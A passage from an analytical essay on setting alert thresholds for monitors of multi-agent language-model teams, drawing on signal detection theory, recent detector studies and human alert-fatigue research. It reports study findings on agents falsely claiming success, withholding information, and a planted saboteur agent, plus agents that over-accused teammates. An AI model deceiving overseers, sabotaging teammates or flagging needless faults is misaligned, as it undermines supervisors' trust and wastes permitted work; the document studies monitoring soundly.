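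For any score, compare the heights of the two bell curves at that point. The height of the genuine curve divided by the height of the harmless curve is the likelihood ratio. It is the number of times likelier that score is to come from a genuine problem than from a harmless case. The expected cost of staying silent is proportional to p × (height of genuine curve) × (cost of a miss). The expected cost of reporting is proportional to (1 − p) × (height of harmless curve) × (cost of a false alarm). Reporting is cheaper when

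likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit this rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The cost of a miss is how much worse it is than a hit, and the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is than a correct silence. An alert that comes too late to help therefore lowers the cost of a miss and raises the best threshold. Late alerts are a risk with fast agents. In scripted tests where agents edited at the same time, *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that a detector did no better than no coordination, because its warnings arrived after the edits.

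In the invented example, the odds against a genuine problem are 999 to 1. Suppose one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, or about 33 hours of work at two minutes per false alarm. The right-hand side is then almost exactly 1, and the best threshold is 1.5, where the curves cross halfway between their averages. This threshold catches about 93% of genuine problems and produces 667 false alarms. Its misses and false alarms together are as bad as about 1,335 false alarms, compared with more than 5,000 for the conservative threshold, which misses five problems. The conservative threshold would be best only if a miss were about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, equivalent to 22 minutes of work.

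By this calculation, the liberal setting is right, even though an alert that barely passes the threshold is no more likely to be real than a case picked at random. Such an alert is still worth reviewing because 999 wasted reviews are slightly less harmful, under the formula, than one miss.

The best threshold depends heavily on the base rate. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers set the thresholds for screening donated blood. Clinics later used the tests, with the same thresholds, to diagnose people in groups where the estimated number infected ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If errors did the same harm in every group, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, would have fallen from about 3,000 in the group with the lowest infection rate to nearly 1 in the group with the highest. Similarly, a detector tuned on one team of agents may need a very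 different threshold on another.

Supervisors are unlikely to find the best alerting threshold by trial and error. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often can't identify the best setting, partly because the information they need is hard to collect. A supervisor sees which of her alerts were false, but she may never learn how many problems the detector missed.

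### When the reviewing time runs out

The threshold that minimizes total loss in the example produces 677 alerts a day, which take more than 22 hours to review. The formula counts two minutes for every alert, including the 677th, as if the supervisor could always find another two minutes just as easily.

Suppose instead that she has eight hours and spends them all on alerts, enough time for 240. If more arrive, she handles 240 of them in no particular order and never gets to the rest.

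| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarms | Review time needed | Real problems found in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 13 | 37 minutes | 5.0 |
| 2.0 | 84% | 227 | 7.9 hours | 8.4 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 667 | 22.6 hours | 3.3 |
| 1.36 | 95% | 876 | 29.5 hours | 2.6 |

Lowering the threshold helps the supervisor find more real problems until her day is full, after which she finds fewer. At a threshold of 1.5, supposedly the best setting, she works all day and finds fewer real problems than at the conservative setting. Once she is at capacity, the number of real problems she finds is 240 times the precision, which falls with every further drop in the threshold. *Constraint Migration* (2026) proves more generally that when alerts exceed a security team's capacity to investigate them, useful output stays level if precision is constant and declines if precision falls as alerts increase.

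These figures favour the liberal settings because they are based on the assumption that her 240th judgement is as good as her first. But they also put those settings at a disadvantage, because she need not choose at random. If she took the highest scores first, she would still find about 8.4 problems at the two lowest thresholds, so the lower threshold would neither harm nor help her.

Giving false alarms more weight can correct the formula. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people reviewing AI drafts, adds a congestion penalty because each extra minute spent on one draft lengthens the wait for the others. In the example, the formula would give a threshold of 2 if a false alarm counted about 4.5 times as much as before. The added weight is the value of the alerts she could have examined instead. Designers cannot look it up beforehand because it depends on how many other alerts arrive and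 how good they are.

Fixed penalties for errors can lead to absurd advice. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested policies on 125 agent actions and weighted a miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent every action to a person. The researchers chose the ratio, and according to the paper, a less extreme one would have changed the result.

Another way to choose an alert threshold is to start from a limit on false alarms or total alerts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) caps the false-alarm rate and looks for the threshold that catches the most real problems within that cap, which avoids having to decide how bad each kind of error is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold based on the number of alerts a team can handle. Limiting the number of alerts is safer for a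 growing team of agents, because a constant false-alarm rate produces more false alarms as the number of checks rises.

### More agents, more pairs

A detector that compares every pair of agents in a team of n has to make n(n − 1)/2 checks. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the checks. The 10,000 checks in the example would be about two rounds of comparing every pair in a team of 100.

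Agents often work closely with only a few others, however large the team. In that case, genuine problems grow roughly in line with the number of agents, which is slower than the number of checks grows, so the base rate per pair falls. If every pair were equally likely to clash, genuine problems would grow as fast as the checks. Precision would then stay the same, and the supervisor of the doubled team would have four times as many real alerts and four times as many false ones.

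Suppose there is one genuine problem for every ten agents in each round of checks, and d' is still 3. With 50 agents, the liberal threshold gives a 95% hit rate and 107 false alarms per round, for a precision of about 4%. With 100 agents, it gives 433 false alarms and a precision of about 2%. To keep false alarms at 107 per round, the supervisor would have to raise the threshold until the hit rate fell to 84% with 100 agents or 67% with 200, even though d' has not changed.

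Designers can avoid many of these checks by comparing only agents that touch the same files or data. This reduces false alarms without missing more real problems if the skipped pairs can't affect each other, but two coding agents can clash without touching the same file. Some problems also involve more than two agents. In the dining philosophers problem, for example, no pair of philosophers is deadlocked on its own. A detector that checked every group of three among 100 agents would have to examine 161,700 groups.

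### One cause, many alerts

The arithmetic so far counts each check separately, but several checks can concern the same situation. In tests reported in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, between 2 and 32 agents rewrote one file at the same time, and there was always one fewer merge conflict than there were agents. Thirty-two agents therefore produced 31 conflicts with a single cause. A detector that reported every pair of agents working on that file would send 496 alerts.

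Duplicates like these inflate precision. If 31 of 100 alerts are genuine but all describe the same problem, the supervisor has learned about only one problem. Axelsson worked around this by treating ten log records as one event, but he named the choice of unit as an unsolved difficulty for his analysis.

False alarms also repeat. If the bulk update in the price service runs only at start-up, a detector without this information may raise the same false alarm after every later edit to either function. Lowering the threshold adds whole sets of these repeated reports.

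Related false alarms arrive in bursts, though their average number is the same as if they were unrelated. At the liberal threshold, which produces an average of 876 false alarms a day, the daily count would typically vary by about 28 either way if every check were independent, and by about 155 if the checks came in groups of 30 that always gave the same result. A supervisor whose workload is manageable on average could then have more reports than she can handle on some days and time to spare on others. Merging related reports would save her far more work than merging could if the false alarms were unrelated, since she could dismiss a whole group after one look.

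### Better evidence

Better evidence moves the two curves further apart. In the 10,000-check example, raising d' from 3 to 4 while keeping 95% hits cuts false alarms from 876 to about 93, and review time from 30 hours to about three and a half. Raising the original detector's threshold enough to get the same reduction in false alarms would lower its hit rate to 74%. At 95% hits, half of all alerts would be genuine if d' were about 4.75, and a d' of 5 would produce about four false alarms a day.

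One way to reduce false alarms is to combine different kinds of evidence. If a second detector is as good as the first and makes unrelated errors, adding their scores gives a combined d' of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, and only 47 false alarms. A second detector that examines the same two edits and makes the same mistakes adds nothing, even if it reports high confidence. Swets and colleagues similarly warn that counting one piece of medical evidence twice distorts the final estimate.

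They also describe an experiment that improved the evidence. Five general radiologists rated specified features of each mammogram, and a statistical rule combined the ratings into a probability of cancer. With this help, the radiologists could find 13 percentage points more of the cancers at the same false-alarm rate, or cut the false-alarm rate by 12 points at the same hit rate. The gain depended on cases with known diagnoses, which the researchers needed to work out how much weight to give each feature. Doing the same for coordination problems would first require enough confirmed failures, which are slow to collect because they are rare.

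## How well current tools detect coordination problems among language-model agents

Most detectors that researchers have tested on teams of language-model agents separate trouble from normal work less well than the invented detector in the 10,000-check example, which had a d' of 3. Some still have high published precision, largely because their tests contain a far higher share of failures than ordinary work probably does.

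### What there is to detect

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected logs of 1,642 runs from seven systems in which language-model agents work together on programming, mathematics or general tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups, a scheme they call MAST.

| Group | Share | Types, with the share of each |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing context (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
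| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Checking of the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all failures found, not of runs. Misalignment between agents is the group closest to what a coordination detector should find. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone service had information about the required username format but didn't send it to the supervising agent, which didn't request it, and the login kept failing. But the largest type of failure in this group, an agent acting against its own reasoning, involves only one agent. Without it, the group accounts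 for about 19% of failures.

Six experts developed the scheme by reading 150 logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noting what went wrong without using a preset list of failures. Three annotators then labelled the same logs independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to write the definitions. People can therefore label these failures consistently, although the 0.88 comes from only 15 logs and followed hours of discussion.

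Cemri and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label the rest because doing it by hand would have taken too long. Given worked examples, o1 found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and 83% of its labels were right. Those figures and its overall accuracy of 94% imply that about 16% of the possible labels actually applied and that its false-alarm rate was about 3%. If a type of failure occurred in one case in a hundred, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only about 21% of o1's labels for it were right. That is good enough for studying failures in bulk, but if a supervisor received those labels as alerts, about four out of five would be false alarms.

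A correctly labelled failure may also have done no harm. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91% contained at least one error. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to successful and failed runs and found repeated steps common in both, at 59% in one group and 71% in the other for the model Gemini 3 Flash. A detector that reported every such problem would therefore flag most successful runs.

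Errors that the agents fail to correct are a better sign of trouble. In the debates, a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. Pitre and colleagues used a different labelling prompt for each group, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, agents using Gemini 3 Flash also checked results incorrectly more often when they failed, in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

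Nobody has measured how common such failures are with the newest models. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of identical models 32 tasks that one copy could solve alone, and split the information for each task evenly between the two copies. The weakest of the 11 models succeeded about half as often in pairs as they did alone. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in pairs. Newer models probably lose less. Genuine problems would then be rarer and, by the formula for precision, a larger share of alerts would be false.

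### Comparing two agents' code

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested a detector that compares two coding agents' code before anyone merges it. The agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote half the functions in a class, a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that use it. Neither could see the other's half or the code that sets up the shared data. To provoke clashes, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, where a program looks entries up by key.

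The detector converts each half into a syntax tree, an outline of the program's structure, and reports mismatches, such as when one half treats a record as a list and the other as a dictionary. It makes no calls to a language model, so running it costs almost nothing. A merge counts as a real failure if the combined class passes fewer than half of its tests. Chacón Sartori ran 51 tasks with four versions of the specification, the written description of what each function should do. The false-alarm rates and the last column below follow from his counts.

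| Specification | Failed merges | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Precision of reporting every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 18 of 51 | 56% | 39% (13 of 33) | 43.5% | 35% |
| Full descriptions, no examples | 28 of 51 | 57% | 30% (7 of 23) | 69.6% | 55% |
| Simplified descriptions | 35 of 51 | 66% | 31% (5 of 16) | 82.1% | 69% |
| Function signatures only | 43 of 51 | 67% | 13% (1 of 8) | 96.7% | 84% |

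The detector's precision rises down the table mainly because failures become more common. With signatures only, a program that reported every task without reading any code would have been right 84% of the time. If the detector had kept the hit and false-alarm rates it had with full specifications, the higher base rate would have raised its precision from 43.5% to 88%.

A difference in data structure may also be better evidence of a coordination problem when agents see only signatures. Full descriptions often name the data structure to use, but an agent that stores something differently inside its own functions may still satisfy the description, in which case the difference is harmless. Agents given only signatures choose structures by their own preferences, and a difference usually breaks the merged class. But the 13% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm among eight sound merges, which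 is too few to show how much better the evidence became.

In a codebase where one merge in a hundred failed, the bottom row's rates would give a precision of about 5%. The detector would also still miss some failures. For example, it can't catch two agents that both use dictionaries but with different key names, because the structures match. Some of the misses may not have been clashes, though. A single agent working from signatures passed only 56% of the tests, so some merged classes presumably failed because the task was hard to guess.

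### Warning that a debate is going wrong

Pitre and colleagues also tried to predict errors one round before they began, using 304 debates, half of which ended with the wrong answer. In 44% of the debates, agents made one of these errors, premature consensus, by settling on an answer without checking the evidence.

One simple rule warned whenever the agents' answers differed. It gave advance warning of 97% of cases of premature consensus, but its precision was 45%, almost exactly the base rate. The published figures imply that it also warned in 94% of the debates where premature consensus never occurred. Most debates begin with disagreement, so its presence does little to predict how they will go.

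A statistical model trained on how the answers and stated confidence changed from round to round did better, with a hit rate of 69%, precision of 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 36%. It doesn't process the messages, so it needs little compute. GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the whole debate up to that point, had a hit rate of 46% and precision of 46%, little better than guessing.

Some problems have a clearer early sign, such as an agent giving no answer, after which the others may go on without resolving what it didn't know. A rule that warned whenever any agent gave no answer caught 92% of the cases where this happened, with 74% precision. The trained model had 88% precision but caught only 74% of the cases.

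A language model produced the error labels that the detectors had to predict. Two rounds of labelling for premature consensus agreed on 81% of debates, so some apparent false alarms and misses are probably labelling mistakes.

### Monitors that step in without a person

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) used a detector to restart the agents' work instead of alerting anyone. In their main game, one agent knows what the culprit looks like and another knows what each suspect looks like. They exchange questions and answers to identify the culprit, and they lose if they make one wrong accusation.

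The monitor measures how sure an agent is of its next move. When a language model writes a suspect's number, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and a wide spread of probabilities is a sign of confusion. The monitor feeds three statistics about that spread, along with the turn number, into a simple classifier trained on 210 games with known outcomes. If the classifier's estimate of the chance of success falls below a threshold, the game restarts.

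With the model Qwen 2.5 72B, allowing one restart raised the share of games won from 60% to 70%, and allowing two raised it to 72%. The average game grew from 24 turns to 32 with one restart and 43 with two. A false alarm discards a conversation that was going well and adds the turns needed to repeat it, but it doesn't take up anyone's attention, and the cap on restarts limits the wasted turns. A liberal threshold is therefore easier to justify, but it doesn't make a poor monitor useful. The worst of the trained classifiers added about seven turns per game and raised the share of wins only to 62%.

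Barbi and colleagues read 50 cases in which the monitor had intervened and found no identifiable problem in 24% of them. In 48%, an agent had passed on false information, which is a single agent's mistake but misleads its partner.

Restarting works only if the agents can undo what they have done. In a second game, agents share a stock of fish and can't put back what they have caught, so the monitor can only make them repeat their latest discussion. With an older Qwen model, the stock's survival rate rose from 35% to 55%, but the test had just 20 games and the margins of error were about 20 points either way.

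For *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read the log of a team of agents after every step and either let the run continue or stop it and name the agent and step at fault. They define a genuine problem as the earliest error whose correction could have turned a failed run into a success. On about 2,300 runs they collected and on an outside benchmark, their model outperformed much larger ones, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

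The runs labelled safe were unusually clean, because successful runs were kept only if they contained no invalid tool use and a language model judged every turn to be in line with its goal. That makes sense for training, but successful runs with a few stumbles are the most likely to set off false alarms, and in the debates nine out of ten successful runs had at least one stumble. Checking after every step also gives false alarms many chances to occur. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, 39% of healthy 50-step runs would be stopped at least once.

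### Naming the agent and the step

After a run fails, the supervisor needs to know which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task, and three ways for a language model to do it: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly deciding which half of the log contains the mistake. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, the reported accuracy at identifying the step where the mistake occurred was 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

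Later methods score higher, but a simple rule can also score well on some tests. In tests of single agents, *Structural Baselines* found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of those failures the agent gave up, and by convention the labels place the fault at the point where it did. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that demonstrably made success impossible, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Several published systems clearly outperformed such rules on other benchmarks, so some of the reported skill is real.

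The correct diagnosis of a failure can be disputed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 published failures of agent teams and found that faults often arose before the step that human labellers had called decisive. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language-model judges disagreed about the detailed cause even when given the same runs and definitions. An alert that names an agent is therefore a suggestion about where to start looking.

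Who&When contains only failed runs, so it can show whether a method blames the wrong agent but not how often it raises false alarms on successful runs. This matters because language models can be extremely liberal judges. In *Structural Baselines*, one judge called 99% of runs failures. About 90% of the runs had failed, so the judge would have looked accurate, but even its stated probabilities ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance. Models can also err in the other direction. When Zhang and colleagues trained their auditor in a single stage, it learned to call every run safe.

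### Agents that accuse their teammates

Agents can also watch for problems within their own team. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4 mini cook soup together in a video game, in three-minute episodes. In most episodes, one copy had hidden instructions to misbehave. It might promise one thing and do another, take over other players' jobs, or leave ingredients where they slowed everybody down. For each kind of misbehaviour, teammates directed a complaint at the right player in 88% to 97% of episodes.

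Heo and colleagues also ran teams in which nobody misbehaved, to measure the effect of suspicion. These teams served an average of 8.0 soups when the instructions told agents only to point out bottlenecks, but 5.0 when the instructions told them to identify who was causing a breakdown and correct that player. In the chat logs, agents treated ordinary delays as a teammate's fault, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

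The stronger instructions did help against the player who misplaced ingredients, raising output by 2.1 soups, from 2.7 to 4.8. But they lowered output by 3.0 soups in sound teams, so they would raise average output only if more than about 59% of teams had such a player. A liberal setting can therefore reduce output even when no human reads the alerts.

### How well the detectors separate trouble from normal work

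Many of these studies don't measure false alarms directly. Barbi and colleagues count games won, and Heo and colleagues count soups served. Those results include the damage from false alarms, but a supervisor couldn't use them to predict how many alerts she would receive. The main score in *AgentForesight* has the same drawback because it combines misses and false alarms. Readers can calculate a separate false-alarm rate from the figures reported by Chacón Sartori, Pitre and colleagues, and Cemri and colleagues.

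For comparison, two studies tested failure detection in single agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent wrongly reports success. Its detector, which uses word patterns in the log, caught 72% of these runs by flagging the most suspicious 10% of all runs, and half of the flagged runs did contain a false report of success. The strongest language-model judge caught 13% at the same flagging rate, compared with 10% for random flagging. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a statistical monitor that caught 54% of failures with a 17% false-alarm rate.

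The d' values below follow from the published figures and assume two bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling finished logs of teams (Cemri and colleagues) | 77% | 3% | 2.6 |
| Comparing code, all four specifications (Chacón Sartori) | 63% | 33% | 0.8 |
| Predicting premature consensus, trained model (Pitre and colleagues) | 69% | 36% | 0.8 |
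| Predicting premature consensus, any disagreement (Pitre and colleagues) | 97% | 94% | 0.3 |
| Predicting that a missing answer stays unresolved, any missing answer (Pitre and colleagues) | 92% | 14% | 2.5 |
| Finding false reports of success, single agents (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) | 72% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Statistical monitor, single agents (Dubey) | 54% | 17% | 1.1 |

Some of these tasks are much easier than others. The model that labelled finished logs could read each one in full, and a missing answer is an obvious warning sign. The code comparison and both predictors of premature consensus had more ambiguous evidence, and each has a d' below 1. A detector with a d' of 0.8, set to catch 95% of genuine problems, would also flag about 80% of harmless cases. In the 10,000-check example, that would mean about 8,000 false alarms a day instead of 876.

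Exact checks can avoid this. Dubey also tested a program that uses the data an agent received to recalculate the total the agent reported. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 sound runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Running tests on a team's merged code is a similar check. Both require someone to specify the right result in advance.

### Preventing the clash

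*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs. About one in three included a detection, but none of those detections led to a successful repair. In the cooking game, teams recovered best when the same message named the culprit and described what had gone wrong, but for misplaced ingredients only 31% of episodes contained such a message.

To test whether conflict reports help with repairs, Chacón Sartori gave a third agent two conflicting halves of a class and asked it to combine them. When the agent worked from function signatures, the merged class passed 53% of its tests, with or without the detector's report. When it worked from the full specification, the class passed 89% without the report and 82% with it. The agent can learn from a report that one half uses lists and the other uses dictionaries, but it needs the specification to know which is right. A person might make better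 use of the report, but would still need to know what the code was meant to do.

Giving the writing agents full specifications from the start also prevented many of the clashes, which left fewer to detect. Failed merges fell from 43 of 51 to 18. Pitre and colleagues report that giving agents in the debates a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* directly compares detection with prevention on the NP-Bench benchmark. Its planner starts from a list of the files each job will change and the interfaces that job relies on (the agreed formats in which parts of a program exchange data), then works in three steps.

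1. It puts jobs that would change the same file into separate batches, so that they never run at the same time.
2. It orders the merges so that a job that changes an interface goes in before any job that uses it.
3. It tells each agent, before work starts, which files to leave alone and which interface changes to expect.

The detector in the comparison watches the agents' files and warns an agent when a teammate changes something that agent's work depends on. The merged code worked in one of nine scripted scenarios with no coordination, four with the detector and all nine with the planner. The one success without coordination was a control scenario with unrelated jobs. The detector matched the planner when agents worked one after another, but its warnings came too late when they worked at the same time. Across the nine scenarios, the detector reduced merge conflicts only from 13 to 12, while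 the planner reduced them to zero.

The paper also tests live agents on a job like the price service. One agent changes an invoice amount from dollars to cents while another writes code that adds up invoices. The two edits merge cleanly but give wrong totals. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agents failed all 15 attempts without coordination and all 15 with the detector, but succeeded in all 15 with the planner. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five attempts with the planner.

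The test is small and favours the planner. The warnings were deliberately vague, telling an agent only that a teammate might be editing a certain file, while the plan spelled out the exact change from dollars to cents. The live results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from timing and how much from better information. The researcher also wrote the list of files and interfaces by hand for every job. If such a list is complete and the agents obey it, the planner will always prevent overlapping edits. In the scenario that tested obedience, all five agents obeyed the list. The paper says little about false alarms. It reports no warnings in the control and a false-positive rate of zero in one other scenario, where the detector warned the two services affected by a change and did not warn an unrelated one.

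Planning can cause the equivalent of a false alarm by making an agent wait for a teammate whose edit would have caused no trouble. It can also miss a real problem. In the price service, if the bulk update went into its own file, the planner would have found no overlap and let both agents work at once. If both jobs had listed the same file, it would have run them one after the other, and the second agent could have seen the cache before writing its bulk update.

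## What too many alerts do to the person supervising

Real supervisors put alerts off, skim them, lose concentration and approve things they haven't read, unlike the supervisor in the 10,000-check example, who spends two minutes on every alert and judges the last one of the day as well as the first. People often call all of these problems "alert fatigue", but they have different causes, and removing one cause can leave the others in place.

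### Several causes under one name

| What goes wrong | What drives it | How it would show in the records |
|---|---|---|
| The queue outgrows the time available | The number of alerts and the minutes each one takes | Alerts that nobody opened |
| The person responds late or not at all because most alerts are false ("cry wolf") | Low precision | Slow responses to genuine alerts, even on quiet days |
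| Vigilance falls | Long hours of watching for something rare | More errors late in a shift |
| Approval becomes a reflex | Repeated requests that nearly always deserve a yes | Very short reviews, however complicated the request |

Alerts can have very low precision even when there is no queue. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an air traffic system in West Africa and classified 313 of them as false. The alerts came over 11 months, at a rate of less than one a day, so the controllers almost certainly had time to check them.

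In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. separately varied the share of alarms that people had to pick out (2%, 6% or 10%) and the interval at which information appeared (one, four or eight seconds). The pace affected how well people detected the target alarms, but the share did not. All three shares are low, so the result doesn't show that people treat alarms that are right 2% of the time like alarms that are usually right.

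Evidence on vigilance in this kind of work is weaker. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring it in security centres as the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift, but the field evidence they cite for such a drop is analysts' own impressions.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

A supervisor can trust a detector in two ways. She can act when it reports something, and she can get on with other work when it doesn't. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls the first compliance and the second reliance.

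In principle, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the share of silences that are truly harmless. At the liberal threshold in the 10,000-check example, only 1.1% of alerts are genuine, while about one silence in 18,000 is a missed problem. The supervisor therefore has good reason to doubt each alert, and even better reason to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. If people kept compliance and reliance separate, a liberal detector would slow their response to alerts but leave them free to concentrate on other work in between.

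People don't seem to keep compliance and reliance fully separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge below it. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, and they had to press a key if the value left that range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

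One group worked without an aid. The other three each had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms, and one raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Group | What the aid did | d' of the students' answers | Average time to respond to a failure | Time to respond when the aid correctly reported one |
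|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect aid | 40 hits | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Aid with false alarms | 40 hits, 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Aid with misses | 8 hits, 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

The misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed some failures watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of those failures, but did somewhat worse with the joystick. When the aid did report a failure, they responded as fast as the students with a perfect aid.

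The false alarms affected both. Students took about four times as long to respond to a genuine alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still went along with 35% of the false ones. Their joystick tracking was also worse before any alert had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses and 131 or less for the other two groups. This aid never missed a failure, so the students had no reason to look at the gauge while the aid was silent, but they evidently did. They were worse at spotting failures than the students who had no aid.

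Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The aid with false alarms interrupted people 72 times, while the aid with misses interrupted them only 8 times. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may form a low opinion of the whole system and trust it less even when it is silent. Or they may check the gauge before the next alert so they are ready to judge it. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explanations is right.

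### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are worse than misses. Their groups had only seven or eight usable participants each, and the two faulty aids differed significantly in their effect on spotting failures but not on tracking error. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, also supports this conclusion. They tracked the eyes of pilots using an aid that was 60% reliable and biased towards either false alarms or misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

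A year later Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, got nearly the opposite result. Student pilots did a joystick tracking task while a display warned them of aircraft on a collision course. For the first twelve pilots, the display made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. For another twelve, a lower alert threshold produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The second group was better at telling conflicts from non-conflicts (a d' of 3.38, against 1.89 for the first) and also did better on the tracking task. Their responses were about a second slower in some conditions.

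Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain. They suspect the slower responses helped, because the aircraft had moved closer by then and the danger was easier to judge. Waiting would not help a supervisor judge two finished edits, because the edits don't change.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wickens and Colcombe tested a moderate shift towards false alarms, which left about 70% of alerts genuine. Dixon and colleagues compared two extremes, and 56% of the alerts from their aid with false alarms were genuine. A somewhat liberal detector may well help people while a very liberal one hurts them. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems where well under half of alerts are genuine, and neither experiment tested a rate anywhere near 1%.

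Neither experiment shows which error does more harm in practice. A student who missed a failure saw the screen flash red and went on to the next trial, while a missed coordination problem could waste a week of work.

Field data on air traffic control give some evidence against the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alerts make people slow to respond to true ones or likely to ignore them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, of which 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Because controllers watch the traffic themselves, they had often acted before the alert came.

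*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 91% of en-route low-altitude warnings were nuisances. The estimate is based partly on how often and when air traffic controllers responded, so it can't be used to test whether they were ignoring alerts that mattered.

### When a slow response makes sense

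A supervisor who lets a 1% alert wait isn't necessarily tired. Suppose a check takes c minutes, and catching a genuine problem now instead of later saves B minutes of work. Dropping everything to check is worthwhile if

precision × B > c

If checking an alert takes two minutes, catching a problem immediately has to save more than about seven minutes to make up for the time spent checking alerts at the conservative threshold in the 10,000-check example, where precision is 27%. At the liberal threshold, where precision is 1.1%, it has to save about three hours.

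People can come close to this kind of calculation. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) paid participants for accurate tracking and for quick responses to warnings, and varied the precision of the warnings. People responded fast when precision was high and mostly late when it was low. At intermediate precision, they tended to respond either at once or after a delay, with few response times in between. Getty and colleagues found that these strategies were essentially the best available given the bonuses and penalties.

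If that result holds outside the laboratory, telling supervisors to take alerts more seriously means asking them to perform worse on the measures they are judged by. They would respond to alerts faster if a larger share of the alerts were correct, or if their employer changed what it rewards.

But people don't always adjust so well. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer had students look for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. The students only partly adjusted to the indicator's quality, and were still responding to worthless warnings at the end of the experiment.

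A supervisor of agents would find it harder to adjust than either group, because real problems are so rare. At a precision of 1.1%, the chance that 100 alerts in a row are false is about one in three. A supervisor who has seen 100 false alerts in a row therefore can't tell from them whether her detector is poor or useless.

### A detector followed by a busy person

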